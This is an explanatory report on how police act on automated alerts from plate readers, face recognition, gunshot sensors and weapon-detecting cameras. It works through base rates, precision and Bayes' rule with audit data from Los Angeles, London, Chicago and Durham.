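# Handing automated suspicion alerts to armed responders: base rates, confidence and human checks

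## The path from an automated alert to an armed officer

Police forces use software to search camera footage, sound recordings and databases for signs of crime. An alert is a machine output indicating that a person, object, sound or place may be connected to a crime or threat. It might flag a wanted man's face in a crowd, the number plate of a stolen car or a bang that resembles gunfire. A reviewer may check the alert before police act, and a dispatcher or detective may pass it on. The responder is the armed officer who meets the person flagged. A handoff is the transfer of an alert, and of responsibility for acting on it, to someone else.

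In August and September 2025, Los Angeles police cameras read license plates about 210 million times. The cameras inside patrol cars produced some 50,000 alerts, many of them duplicates, on 5,911 different plates. Officers recovered 337 stolen vehicles and arrested 74 people. In another 161 alerts, the camera had read the plate correctly but the car was not stolen, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). The department's records are too incomplete to show in how many of those 161 cases officers pulled the driver over.

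### The links of the chain

An alert usually starts with a camera or microphone. Software compares the recording with a reference, such as a photograph or a list of license plates, and scores how well they match. If the score passes a threshold that the police or the vendor chose beforehand, the system issues an alert. The number of people who then review the alert varies. A plate alert in a patrol car goes straight to the officers inside, who both review it and respond to it. A face search in New York goes through a specialist investigator, peer reviewers and a supervisor before the detective who requested it gets a name.

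| Link | Information held there | What often goes missing at the next handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The image or sound itself, with its blur, angle and noise | How poor the recording was |
| Score | How closely the recording fits the reference | The number, and the near misses |
| Threshold | The cut-off, and any tests of its error rates | How often alerts at this setting prove wrong |
| Reviewer | Recording and reference side by side | The reviewer's doubts, and how long the check took |
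| Dispatcher or detective | The reviewer's verdict, other calls, other evidence | That the report began with a machine; that someone has since cancelled it |
| Responder | The scene and the person | What the officer found there |
| Outcome record | Whether the alert was right | The lesson for whoever sets the threshold |

In Los Angeles, the alert on a patrol car's screen does not immediately show why a plate is listed. It may concern a stolen car, a suspect in a violent crime or a missing person, and officers have to look up the record to find out which. In New York, under the NYPD policy *Facial Recognition* (2026), a detective receives a "possible match report" with the image of the unknown person and a notice that the match alone does not justify an arrest. The policy's description of that report mentions neither the score nor the other candidates the software returned, so the detective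 may never learn how close the next candidate came. An alert can lose even more information when it is passed on by telephone. In 2025, an alert about a bag of Doritos brought an officer to a Maryland high school in response to a "suspicious person with a weapon", although school safety staff had already cancelled the alert, according to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025).

Some agencies try to keep the caveat with the result when they share it. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Privacy Policy* (2022) requires every identification sent to another agency to include a statement that the result is an investigative lead and not a positive identification.

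Without a record of outcomes, nobody can find out how often alerts are right. The software in Los Angeles patrol cars lets an officer pick one outcome per alert, and enters "no action taken" if the officer picks nothing. That entry, which appears on 4,575 alerts, therefore doesn't show whether the officer decided to let the car go or failed to fill in the form. The Office of the Inspector General found that the outcome chosen for another 1,182 alerts did not match what had happened. London's Metropolitan Police keeps a better log of its live facial recognition cameras. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives the size of the watchlist, the threshold, the true and false alerts, the arrests and an estimate of the faces seen for each deployment.

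### Five kinds of system

Face recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, which measures how alike they are according to the algorithm, not the probability that they belong to one person. Police use the software in two ways. After a crime, an investigator submits a picture of the unknown person, called the probe, and the software searches a gallery of known faces, such as arrest photographs, for the most similar ones. A trained reviewer then compares the candidates by eye. Live face recognition scans the faces of everybody who walks past a camera on a van or lamppost and compares them with a watchlist of people whom the police or courts want to find. When a score passes a set threshold, nearby officers receive both images and decide whether to approach, as the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains. The Metropolitan Police set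 the threshold at 0.64 in 2026 and mostly used watchlists of 17,000 to 18,000 faces.

Acoustic gunshot detection uses microphones on lamp posts and buildings. A bang reaches each microphone at a slightly different moment, and the software uses the differences to compute where the sound came from. An algorithm then classifies the sound. Fireworks, backfiring cars and helicopters can all set off a false report, according to the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Police Technology*, so the system sends a reviewer a recording that runs from two seconds before the event to four seconds after it. ShotSpotter, the best-known product, puts the alert on a dispatcher's screen or an officer's phone within 60 seconds of the shot, according to its manufacturer SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions*.

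Camera weapon detection runs on ordinary surveillance cameras. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that examines footage for objects resembling firearms. Company staff review what the software flags and forward anything that worries them to the school, where officials decide whether to involve the police. Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026) reports a state inspector general's findings on the system's use in Baltimore County, Maryland. Staff filtered out 96 percent of what the software first flagged, and fewer than 1 percent of the alerts they forwarded over two years required a call to police. Some of the other forwarded alerts concerned replica guns or objects that deserved a second look, so not all of them were plain mistakes.

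Number-plate readers turn a photograph of a plate into text and compare it with "hot lists" of plates linked to thefts, other crimes or missing people. A match can be wrong because the camera misread the plate, such as a 7 as a 2, or because the list is out of date and may still include a stolen car that its owner has recovered. In Roseville, California, the cameras had misread the plate in 71 percent of 1,427 alerts over two years, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). Police also keep the reads and search them later. Some products can find a car by make, model and colour when the plate number is unknown.

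Crime forecasts start from police records and need no sensor. One type divides a city into small areas and ranks them by the crime that past reports suggest for the coming shift. Another ranks people, using factors such as their arrests, history as victims or associates. SoundThinking sells related software that automates the planning of directed patrols. The output is a map or list that may stay in force for months. It isn't based on a particular event that an officer could check, so an officer who goes to the place and sees nothing has not shown the forecast to be wrong.

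### Fast and slow handoffs

In a fast handoff, officers reach the person within minutes of the alert. Gunshot sensors, weapon-detecting cameras, live face recognition and plate readers in patrol cars all lead to fast handoffs. The officers cannot interview a witness or test an alibi first, so most of what they believe about the person on arrival comes from the alert and whoever relayed it. They also prepare for the worst case. In a high-risk stop, Los Angeles officers call for backup and usually a helicopter, draw their weapons, shelter behind their car and order the occupants out. Of the 68 plate-alert stops that ended in arrest, 46 were high-risk stops. The people who review alerts also have to work quickly. ShotSpotter's reviewers have less than a minute per sound, which the forensic scientist Geoffrey Morrison told AP was not "much time."

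In a slow handoff, days or weeks pass between the match and the arrest. Examples include facial recognition searches after a crime and searches of stored license plate reads. Detectives have time to check where the suspect was, whose phone was near the scene and whether the clothes fit. But they may skip these checks because the match seems conclusive, as happened before several wrongful arrests in the United States.

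San Diego police arrested two men in November 2025 after finding a car by its make and model rather than its plate, according to the lawsuit described in *Two men sue the City of San Diego over alleged wrongful arrest* (Coffey, 2026). In what seems to be the same case, the Institute for Justice reports that the car, a red Alfa Romeo, was five miles away at the time of the crime. One passenger spent nearly a month in jail. Checking where the car was when the crime occurred would have been a small burden compared with that jail time.

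For fast alerts, most of the protection must be in place before the alert goes out: a suitable threshold, a competent reviewer, honest wording on the radio, and a way to get a cancellation to the patrol car. A rule that officers must investigate further is of little use to an officer two minutes away from a supposed gunman. For slow alerts, that rule is the main protection. It should require corroboration, meaning evidence that links the person to the crime without relying on the alert or on resemblance.

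### How to describe accuracy

Suppose a camera reads the plates of 1,000 cars, ten of which are stolen. The base rate, or how common the thing looked for is among everything examined, is 1 percent. The camera flags nine of the ten stolen cars, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases flagged, is 90 percent. It also flags 20 of the 990 other cars, so its false positive rate, the share of innocent cases flagged, is about 2 percent. Police receive 29 alerts, and nine are right, so the precision, the share of alerts that are right, is 31 percent. About two in three alerts are wrong, even though the camera flags only one in fifty of the cars that aren't stolen, because those cars outnumber the stolen ones 99 to 1. Raising the threshold for an alert would spare some of the 20 drivers, but the camera would miss another stolen car or two.

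Published figures often give a different error rate from the one the reader needs. In Croydon on 9 January 2026, London's live facial recognition cameras scanned an estimated 7,720 faces and produced nine alerts, one of them false. The Metropolitan Police recorded a false alert rate of 0.01 percent, which is the share of all scanned faces that triggered a false alert. An officer approaching someone after an alert needs to know the share of alerts that were false, which was 11 percent.

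The base rate can matter more than the quality of the machine. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Metropolitan Police put their rate of false alerts at 0.0003 percent of more than three million faces. The British Transport Police had almost the same rate at London stations, with one false alert in over 330,000 faces. The Metropolitan Police made hundreds of arrests, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that the British Transport Police had no correct alerts. A single alert is too few to measure precision, but it does show that a tiny false positive rate doesn't by itself mean an alert is likely to be correct.

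Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statement proves true. If software is well calibrated, about ninety of every hundred alerts it labels "90 percent" should be real. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and search less for evidence against it. This bias is hard to detect from outside. ShotSpotter's maker told AP that its reviewers agreed with the machine more than 90 percent of the time, but that could be because the machine was accurate or because the reviewers deferred to it.

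### Reasonable suspicion and probable cause

American law sets two standards that an alert may have to help meet. To stop someone briefly, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts the officer can state that would lead a reasonable officer to suspect that person of a crime. A hunch is not enough. An arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard met by facts that make it fairly probable that the person has committed a crime, though still well short of the proof needed for a conviction. Courts have declined to turn either standard into a percentage, so an alert's precision does not directly determine whether an officer may stop or arrest someone.

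For now, police departments set their own rules for acting on alerts. The NYPD does not consider a face match alone enough for a stop, an arrest or a search warrant. Los Angeles requires officers to try to verify a plate record before a stop, so they could still make the stop if the attempt fails.

### The costs of false and missed alerts

For the person flagged, the mildest result is delay and embarrassment. SE Londoner reported that London officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after a false live face alert and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. Few British officers carry guns, but in the United States a stop like this may begin at gunpoint. Officers stopped Brian Hofer and his younger brother that way in 2018, when they were driving to Thanksgiving with their parents, because a plate reader had flagged their car as stolen. Their case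 is one of over a dozen that CBS News verified for *When license plate readers get it wrong*.

The Institute for Justice, which is suing two cities over such cameras, counted 27 wrongful stops and arrests since 2018. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers had pointed guns before they noticed the mistake. The count comes from press and court records, so it probably misses many errors that drew little attention and overstates the share of frightening ones. Only about a third of the mistakes came from the system itself. In the others, officers had entered wrong data or misread its output. Several drivers spent between 12 and 30 days in jail.

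*'Mistakes happen'* (Hargrove and Balc, 2026) describes a legal claim by a 19-year-old in San Diego, who blames a false plate identification for a police shooting in which an officer fired into the car and hit him. ABC 10 News San Diego's *San Diego policer officer who shot vehicle passenger in San Ysidro identified* (2026) reports that the city's police arrested neither the driver nor the wounded passenger in what appears to be the same incident.

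Missed alerts also harm people. Matthews reports that a student wounded in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a 16-year-old girl died, is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's pistol before he fired. When live face recognition misses a wanted person, police lose a chance to arrest them. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) attributes 962 arrests in a year to the cameras, and over a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Officers would have caught some of those arrested without the cameras.

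How to weigh missed threats against false alarms depends on the system. If a system misses a stolen car, the owner may not get it back, which is a poor reason to accept many stops at gunpoint. If it misses a gun in a school, people may die, which is a reason to set a low alert threshold. But officers responding to a report of a gun in a school arrive expecting to shoot, so false alarms are most dangerous for the alerts where people will tolerate the most of them.

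## Estimating how many alerts will be right

In the number-plate example above, counting the cars showed that nine of the camera's 29 alerts were right.

The same count works for any system. Write N for the number of cases examined, b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. Of the N × b real cases, the system flags the share s, which makes N × b × s true alerts. Of the N × (1 − b) innocent cases it flags the share f, which makes N × (1 − b) × f false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives the precision. N appears in every term, so it cancels:

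precision = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Odds make it shorter. In the number-plate example, the odds before any alert that a passing car is stolen are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. An alert multiplies them:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (s ÷ f)

The factor s ÷ f is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the alert is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. For the plate camera, it is 90 percent divided by about 2 percent, or roughly 45. Multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 45 gives 45 to 99, about the same as the count's nine true alerts to 20 false ones.

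This form separates the equipment's performance from the effect of its location. A manufacturer can measure the likelihood ratio on test recordings, but the odds before the alert depend on where police install the equipment. A gunshot sensor with the same likelihood ratio in two districts will have lower precision in the one with fewer shootings.

### A camera that looks for guns

Suppose that cameras in a group of schools record a person holding something a million times a year, and that on five of those occasions the object is a gun. (These figures are invented.) The software flags 99 percent of guns and only 0.1 percent of everything else. Over the year it probably flags all five guns, along with about 1,000 phones, umbrellas and drinks bottles, so about one alert in 200 is right. The likelihood ratio of 990 is excellent, but it multiplies prior odds of only about 1 to 200,000.

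A better detection rate would barely change the share of alerts that are right, because the software already finds nearly every gun. Only fewer false positives would help. For half the alerts to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 200,000, which is roughly how rare the guns are.

A human check multiplies the odds again. Suppose the reviewers in the invented schools let through 4 percent of the harmless objects, roughly as Omnilert's did in Baltimore County, along with 98 percent of the guns. About 40 false alerts and nearly five true ones would then reach the schools, so 11 percent would be right. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's, but in practice they often won't be, because both work from the same picture. If a bag resembles a pistol in one blurred frame, the reviewer may make the same mistake as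 the software.

A false positive rate also needs a unit. If the software checks one frame a second from each of 100 cameras, it processes 8.64 million frames a day. Even one false positive per million frames would then produce eight or nine false alarms a day. A buyer who hears "one in a million" should ask whether that means frames, people or days, and count the base rate in the same unit.

### Searching a gallery of faces

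In a face search, the software compares the probe with every face in the gallery, so each person there is another opportunity for a mistake. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. Multiplying it by the size of the gallery gives the number of false matches to expect per search:

expected false matches ≈ gallery size × false match rate

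"Expected" here means the average over many searches. One search may return no false matches and the next may return three.

If the gallery holds one photograph of each person, a search can return at most one true match. The average number of true matches per search is then the probability that the culprit is in the gallery, multiplied by the probability that the software finds a culprit who is there.

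In an invented case, a man robs a shop, and a detective searches for his face in a gallery of 1,000,000 faces, using a still from the shop's camera. The false match rate is one in a million, so the search yields one false match on average. The probability that the robber is in the gallery is 0.6, and if he is, the software finds him with probability 0.9. The expected number of true matches is therefore 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, which brings the expected total to 1.54. Over many such searches, about 35 percent of matches (0.54 / 1.54) would be right.

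With a gallery of 250,000 and everything else unchanged, the search would yield 0.25 false matches on average. The share of matches that are right would rise to 0.54 out of 0.79, or about 68 percent.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A match is 900,000 times more probable if a particular man in the gallery is the robber than if he is not (0.9 divided by one in a million). But before the search, he was one of a million people who shared a 0.6 probability of including the robber, so the odds that he was the robber were only 0.6 to 1,000,000. Multiplying those odds by 900,000 gives 0.54 to 1, or a probability of 35 percent.

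The chance that a match is right also depends on how many matches the search returns. If false matches occur independently of one another, a lone match in the million-face search has a 54 percent chance of being right, while each of two matches has a 35 percent chance. A New York detective whose match report leaves out the other candidates cannot tell which case applies.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from companies around the world. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines a related measure, the false positive identification rate, as the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return at least one face above the threshold. In the invented case, this rate would be about 63 percent for the larger gallery and 22 percent for the smaller. The larger gallery averages one false match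 per search, but its rate is below 100 percent because some searches return several false matches and others return none.

Many police searches return a fixed number of candidates instead of applying a threshold, as the NIST scientist Grother notes in *Face Recognition* (2026). A list of eight different people contains at least seven wrong ones. If the robber appeared on such lists as often as he scores above the threshold in the invented case, under 7 percent of the names on them would be right.

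### What the simple model leaves out

Cutting the gallery from 1,000,000 to 250,000 will usually remove some culprits as well as innocent people. Suppose the smaller gallery contains the robber with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6. Precision is still much higher than with the larger gallery, at 59 percent instead of 35, but the police find 36 robbers in every 100 searches instead of 54. Over those 100 searches, the larger gallery produces 18 more correct matches and 75 more false ones. Whether it is the better choice depends on what detectives do with a match.

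| Invented search | Expected true matches | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 faces, robber in gallery with probability 0.6 | 0.54 | 1 | 35% |
| 250,000 faces, same probability | 0.54 | 0.25 | 68% |
| 250,000 faces, probability 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 59% |
| 1,000,000 faces, probability 0.6, poor still | 0.36 | 10 | 3% |

The last row assumes that a poor-quality still image lowers the chance of finding the robber from 0.9 to 0.6 and makes false matches ten times as common. A poor image can match the wrong person. Grother gives an example in which a face only 32 by 24 pixels scores highly against a different person. When a face is turned away from the camera, the software misses more true pairs and accepts more false ones. A false match rate measured on good photographs will therefore understate the rate for a poor image, and a threshold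 based on that rate will let too many faces through.

Relatives and lookalikes also complicate the estimate, because an error rate averaged over random strangers is a poor guide to how often a system will mistake a culprit's brother for the culprit. According to Grother, 0.7 percent of Americans are identical twins and 2.4 percent are fraternal twins. When NIST searches a gallery of 12 million arrest photographs, some of the wrong faces with very high scores are twins or siblings of the person searched for. Others result from clerical errors, where the gallery lists one person under two identities and the test counts a correct match as a mistake. A stricter threshold does little to separate identical twins, and a larger gallery is more likely to contain the innocent twin.

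Two people of the same sex, age and ancestry are also more likely to be falsely matched than a random pair. Grother shows results for one algorithm comparing photographs of men aged 20 to 35 at a single threshold. The algorithm falsely matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550. It falsely matched a man born in Poland with one born in Ghana about once in a million comparisons, or less often.

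So the expected number of false matches depends on who is in the gallery as well as on its size. Each group adds its size multiplied by its own false match rate with the probe. At the threshold in Grother's example, a search for a young Ghanaian-born man would yield six or seven false matches for every 10,000 young Ghanaian-born men in the gallery, while the equivalent search for a young Polish-born man among his own group would yield fewer than one. Police would use a stricter threshold for a search of that size, which would reduce both numbers, but the simple formula would still understate the risk to the Ghanaian-born men and overstate it for the Polish-born men.

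### NIST's test results

On good photographs, the best software is far more accurate than the software in the invented example. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 percent of the people who were in the gallery, with the threshold set so that one in 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery returned a false match. At those rates, more than 99 percent of the detective's matches would be right. The example's false match rate reflects a looser threshold or a worse photograph.

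Accuracy has improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned vendor, reports that it came first in NIST's latest tests of searches through arrest photographs, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also reports that its error rate in searches comparing visa and border photographs was more than 40 percent lower than that of its 2025 submission.

The rate in the invented example, one in a million, is also the default false match rate in NIST's one-to-one test of whether two photographs show the same person. At that setting, an algorithm from Iris ID failed to match 1.08 percent of genuine pairs of border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. That result placed it 112th among more than 350 algorithms, so even software well below the top rarely fails to match good photographs.

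Grother tested the limits of face recognition on himself by putting his 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searching it with earlier and later photographs, using ten algorithms. They ranked him first from pictures with heavy shadow, with his head tilted 55 degrees, and even in full profile. A few pictures were still difficult. In one, a single Chinese algorithm placed him 15th. Another failed to put him in the top 50.

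He argues that face search will succeed every time if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the picture has only limited quality problems. Even then, he adds caveats for twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and demographic differences. A detective with a still of an unknown robber cannot confirm that the robber is in the gallery, and the still's quality problems are often more than limited.

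The age of the software matters because police may not be using the version that topped the latest ranking. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave them scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. An algorithm from 2014 gave them a score that is useless as evidence, because 48 percent of such pairs would reach it.

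NIST's main test images are also much better than most crime-scene pictures. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" photographs of 12.3 million people, plus three smaller sets of less controlled ones. For its tests of demographic differences, NIST searches with photographs from visa offices, where staff supervise each sitter, who wears no glasses and faces a dedicated camera in good light.

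NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that missed matches depend strongly on image quality. Grother contrasts a professional arrest photograph, at 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, with an ordinary video image only 240 pixels across. A shop's ceiling camera may also be filming a moving man in a cap. An excellent score on visa photographs therefore shows how well the software works when the search image is good, and a department that searches with video stills needs a test on similar images.

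Differences between demographic groups vary widely by algorithm. NIST searched 727,975 border photographs of people born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. With one algorithm, searches for women who were not in the gallery produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. With another algorithm, no group of women had a false match rate more than three times that of European women.

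Part of the 200-fold gap arose because the gallery held more East Asian women (94,115) than European women (27,994), which created more opportunities for a false match. But this explains a factor of only about three, and West African women also had a higher rate than European women, even though the gallery held only 10,675 of them. After a rough adjustment for group size, false matches per person in the gallery were still 50 to 60 times as common for East Asian and West African women as for European women. NIST cautions that these rates do not carry over to other galleries, so a police force cannot simply apply them to its own.

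South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* cites a 2019 comparison of 189 algorithms, which found that they misidentified Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. A general figure like this is hard to use because NIST's newer results show that the differences range from small to very large, depending on the algorithm. A buyer can't tell from a high overall ranking how large an algorithm's differences are.

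### Live face recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police log of live face recognition covers 6 January to 16 October 2026. Its entries total about 2,880 alerts from an estimated 4.65 million faces. The force classed 17 alerts (0.6 percent) as false, so by its own count more than 99 percent were right. The log lists about 60 others as true but unconfirmed, or gives them no category. Even if all of these were wrong, precision would be about 97 percent.

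The gallery formula helps to explain why London's results are so much better than those of the invented search. The system searches a watchlist of about 18,000 people for each passing face. At a false match rate of one in a million, 4.65 million such searches would produce about 84,000 false alerts. London had seventeen, or about one false match per five billion comparisons. The watchlist is small, the cameras capture faces from fairly close by, and the threshold is strict.

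The base rate helped too. About one face in 1,600 produced a true alert, so people on the list were not very rare in the places the force chose. Sensitivity cannot be calculated from the log, because nobody knows how many people on the list walked past without an alert.

When the British Transport Police trial mentioned above ended, it had still produced only one false match and no arrests, after scanning more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000 (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). At the Metropolitan Police's rate, that many faces would have produced about 300 true alerts. A different watchlist, a different crowd or missed faces could explain the gap.

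Police usually quote errors per face scanned. After the Metropolitan Police won a court case over live facial recognition in 2026, their commissioner, Mark Rowley, said that more than three million people had walked past the cameras in the previous year with only 12 false alerts (Metropolitan Police, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). South East Londoner reports that 0.56 percent of alerts were false in 2025, down from 87.5 percent in 2020. The 2020 figure matches seven false alerts out of eight, so it is based on very few alerts.

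London's error rate is now low whether it is counted per face or per alert, but only the rate per alert helps an officer decide how far to trust an alert. The percentages per face are also so small that they are easy to misreport. The police log gives a rate of 0.00008 percent for a deployment in Uxbridge on 1 October 2026, which had one false alert among 12,308 faces. The correct figure is 0.008 percent, a hundred times higher.

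A true alert means only that the camera identified someone on the watchlist. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that, in the year to September 2025, police were not seeking to arrest most of the people the cameras flagged. The 2026 log shows about 52 arrests for every 100 alerts. The other alerts were not necessarily mistakes, since officers may want to check whether someone is complying with court-imposed conditions. But a precision of 99 percent for identity does not mean that 99 percent of alerts justify an arrest.

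Critics also object to who bears the errors. The BBC reported that eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the faces scanned belonged to Black people. If the share was half, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5 percent of the time. If it was 30 percent, that would happen about 0.2 percent of the time. Ten cases can't establish the size of a difference, but they aren't reassuring unless that share is known.

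Even an accurate algorithm would not settle the complaint about correct alerts. Jake Hurtfurt of Big Brother Watch told South East Londoner that the watchlist itself falls disproportionately on ethnic minorities. The force says imbalances arise because it deploys the cameras in crime hotspots, which often overlap with deprived areas. But the newspaper found that arrests from the cameras did not follow the distribution of offences across London, and that almost half of the 2025 deployments were in wards with a higher Black population than the city's average.

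The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition with much worse results. The federal regulator, quoted by NIST, said the system generated thousands of false matches to supposed shoplifters. Staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). False matches were more common in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. The regulator banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

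## Checking gunshot alerts against what officers find

Gunshot alerts are harder to check than face alerts, which police can usually settle by identifying the person. The sound is over before officers arrive, and an empty street is as consistent with a firework as with a gunman who has fired and left.

### From a bang to an alert

ShotSpotter can locate a bang by comparing when the sound reaches different microphones. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up the bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 metres closer to the first. The points that fit this difference form a curve on the map. A third microphone adds another curve, and the source should lie where the curves cross. The system also uses the angle at which the sound arrives, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter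 Technology* (2021).

The company's reviewer listens to the recordings the software has not discarded, and may add that a recording suggests an automatic weapon or more than one shooter. In Chicago, the alert then appeared in an app, and an analyst in the police district reported it to the city's emergency dispatch office, which sent officers. Officers with the app on their phones could respond without waiting for the dispatcher.

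During a one-year pilot in Durham, North Carolina, that began in December 2022, gunshot alerts went straight to the computers in patrol cars. Cook and Soliman (2024), in *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, found that 93 percent of the alerts went out within 60 seconds of the first shot. Each alert gave officers a time, a precise location and a shot count, but no description of a shooter.

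The system isn't designed to detect every gunshot. Its microphones are unlikely to pick up shots fired inside a building or car, or from a gun with a silencer.

### What the audits counted

Several public bodies and researchers have compared alerts with what officers found. Chicago's Inspector General used the outcome codes that police and dispatchers entered after each response. *ShotSpotter is a Failure. What's Next?* summarises a study in which the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, analysed similar Chicago records. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations Where No Confirmed* (2024) reports an audit covering several months in 2022 and 2023. In Durham, an alert counted as confirmed if officers found evidence of a shooting and filed a crime report.

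| Source | Period | Alerts | What counted as confirmation | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Office of Inspector General | January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 | Outcome code showing evidence of a gun crime | 9.1% |
| MacArthur Justice Center | July 2019 to April 2021 | About 46,000 | Officers found a gun-related crime | 11% |
| New York City Comptroller | Months in 2022 and 2023 | 940 in June 2023 | Police confirmed a shooting | 13% |
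| Cook and Soliman (Durham) | December 2022 to December 2023 | 1,039 | Crime report for a shooting | 16% |

New York's highest confirmed share was 20 percent, according to Smart Cities Dive. In Chicago, the confirmed share stayed low. Between April 2021 and April 2022, 90.4 percent of responses turned up no evidence of a gun crime, according to the MacArthur Justice Center's *Research Findings*.

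SoundThinking, the manufacturer, advertises an accuracy of 97 percent, counting an alert as correct unless a police customer reports a mistake. *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago*, which SoundThinking commissioned from the consultancy Edgeworth Economics, acknowledges that the result depends on how readily customers report errors. Customers have little reason to report most errors, because an officer who finds an empty street doesn't know that the alert was wrong, and nothing happens if he doesn't report it.

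In Durham, Cook and Soliman identified eight shootings with victims in which the system or its reviewers failed. The microphones produced no signal in four, a reviewer wrongly decided that the sound was not gunfire in three, and the alert gave the wrong location in one. If Durham police had reported only those eight errors, the manufacturer's method would have put accuracy above 99 percent, even though officers confirmed only 16 percent of the alerts.

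So the audits' percentages differ from the manufacturer's mostly because the manufacturer counts alerts as successes even when nobody knows whether a gun was fired, and the audits don't.

Missing records add a smaller uncertainty. In Chicago, 8,346 of the 50,176 alerts had no recorded outcome. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects that the data were too incomplete to judge the technology, and points out that the Inspector General acknowledged the gaps. But even if officers had found a gun crime at every one of those 8,346 alerts, only 26 percent of all alerts would have been confirmed, so the gaps can't account for most of the unconfirmed alerts.

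The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that the contract set targets for missed shootings, which the company mostly met, but no target for the share of alerts that police confirmed. A company penalized only for missed shootings has a reason to alert police to doubtful sounds.

### Estimating precision when the truth is unknown

An alert may be right even if officers find no shell casings. City Journal points out that the shooter may have used a revolver, which keeps its casings, or picked the casings up, or officers may have missed them. Many reports from residents also go unconfirmed. Between 2019 and 2022, before the Durham pilot, police confirmed only a quarter of the city's gunfire reports, most of which came from residents. During the pilot, officers in the area with microphones confirmed 34 percent of the incidents that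 residents reported, twice the share for ShotSpotter alerts.

For Durham's alerts, the hard limits on precision are therefore 16 percent, if every unconfirmed alert was false, and 100 percent, if every one was real. To narrow the range, suppose that officers never confirm a false alert. Then:

precision = share of alerts confirmed ÷ share of real shootings that officers manage to confirm

If officers confirm half of all real gunfire, Durham's precision was 33 percent. If they confirm a quarter, it was 65 percent.

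Nobody knows how often officers find proof when somebody has fired a gun, but the 214 incidents with both an alert and a resident's call allow an estimate. Officers confirmed 45 percent of them, so that is the rate if all 214 were real gunfire. Officers also confirmed 73 of the 825 alerts without a call. If they found proof of real gunfire at the same rate there, about 163 of those alerts were real. Adding the 214 gives 377 real alerts out of 1,039, or 36 percent.

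That estimate could be too low. Shots that nobody reports probably leave less evidence, because there are fewer witnesses and often no victim. If officers confirm those shots half as often as reported ones, about 325 of the 825 were real and precision rises to 52 percent. The estimate could also be too high, since a loud firework can set off the microphones and prompt a 911 call. The estimates of 36 and 52 percent rest on assumptions that can't be tested with the Durham data, but both are well above 16 percent and well below 97 percent.

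The same difficulty affects a statistic that supporters often quote, that residents report only about 12 percent of gunfire. Economists calculated it by comparing 911 calls with ShotSpotter alerts, which they treated as a record of real shots. If half of those alerts were false, and residents called only about real shots, the true reporting rate would be about 24 percent. In Durham, residents called 911 for about 21 percent of the incidents that set off an alert, but for about 74 percent of confirmed shootings. The second figure probably overstates how often residents report gunfire, because a call helps officers confirm a shooting.

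Shootings that the system missed are easier to count when someone was hit, because police usually learn about a wounded person. Durham police knew of 52 shootings in the pilot area that wounded or killed someone. ShotSpotter issued alerts for 26 of them, and residents reported 50 by phone. Some of the missed shootings took place indoors or in cars, where the system isn't meant to work. But a department that treated the lack of an alert as evidence that nobody had been shot would have been wrong in half of the 52 cases.

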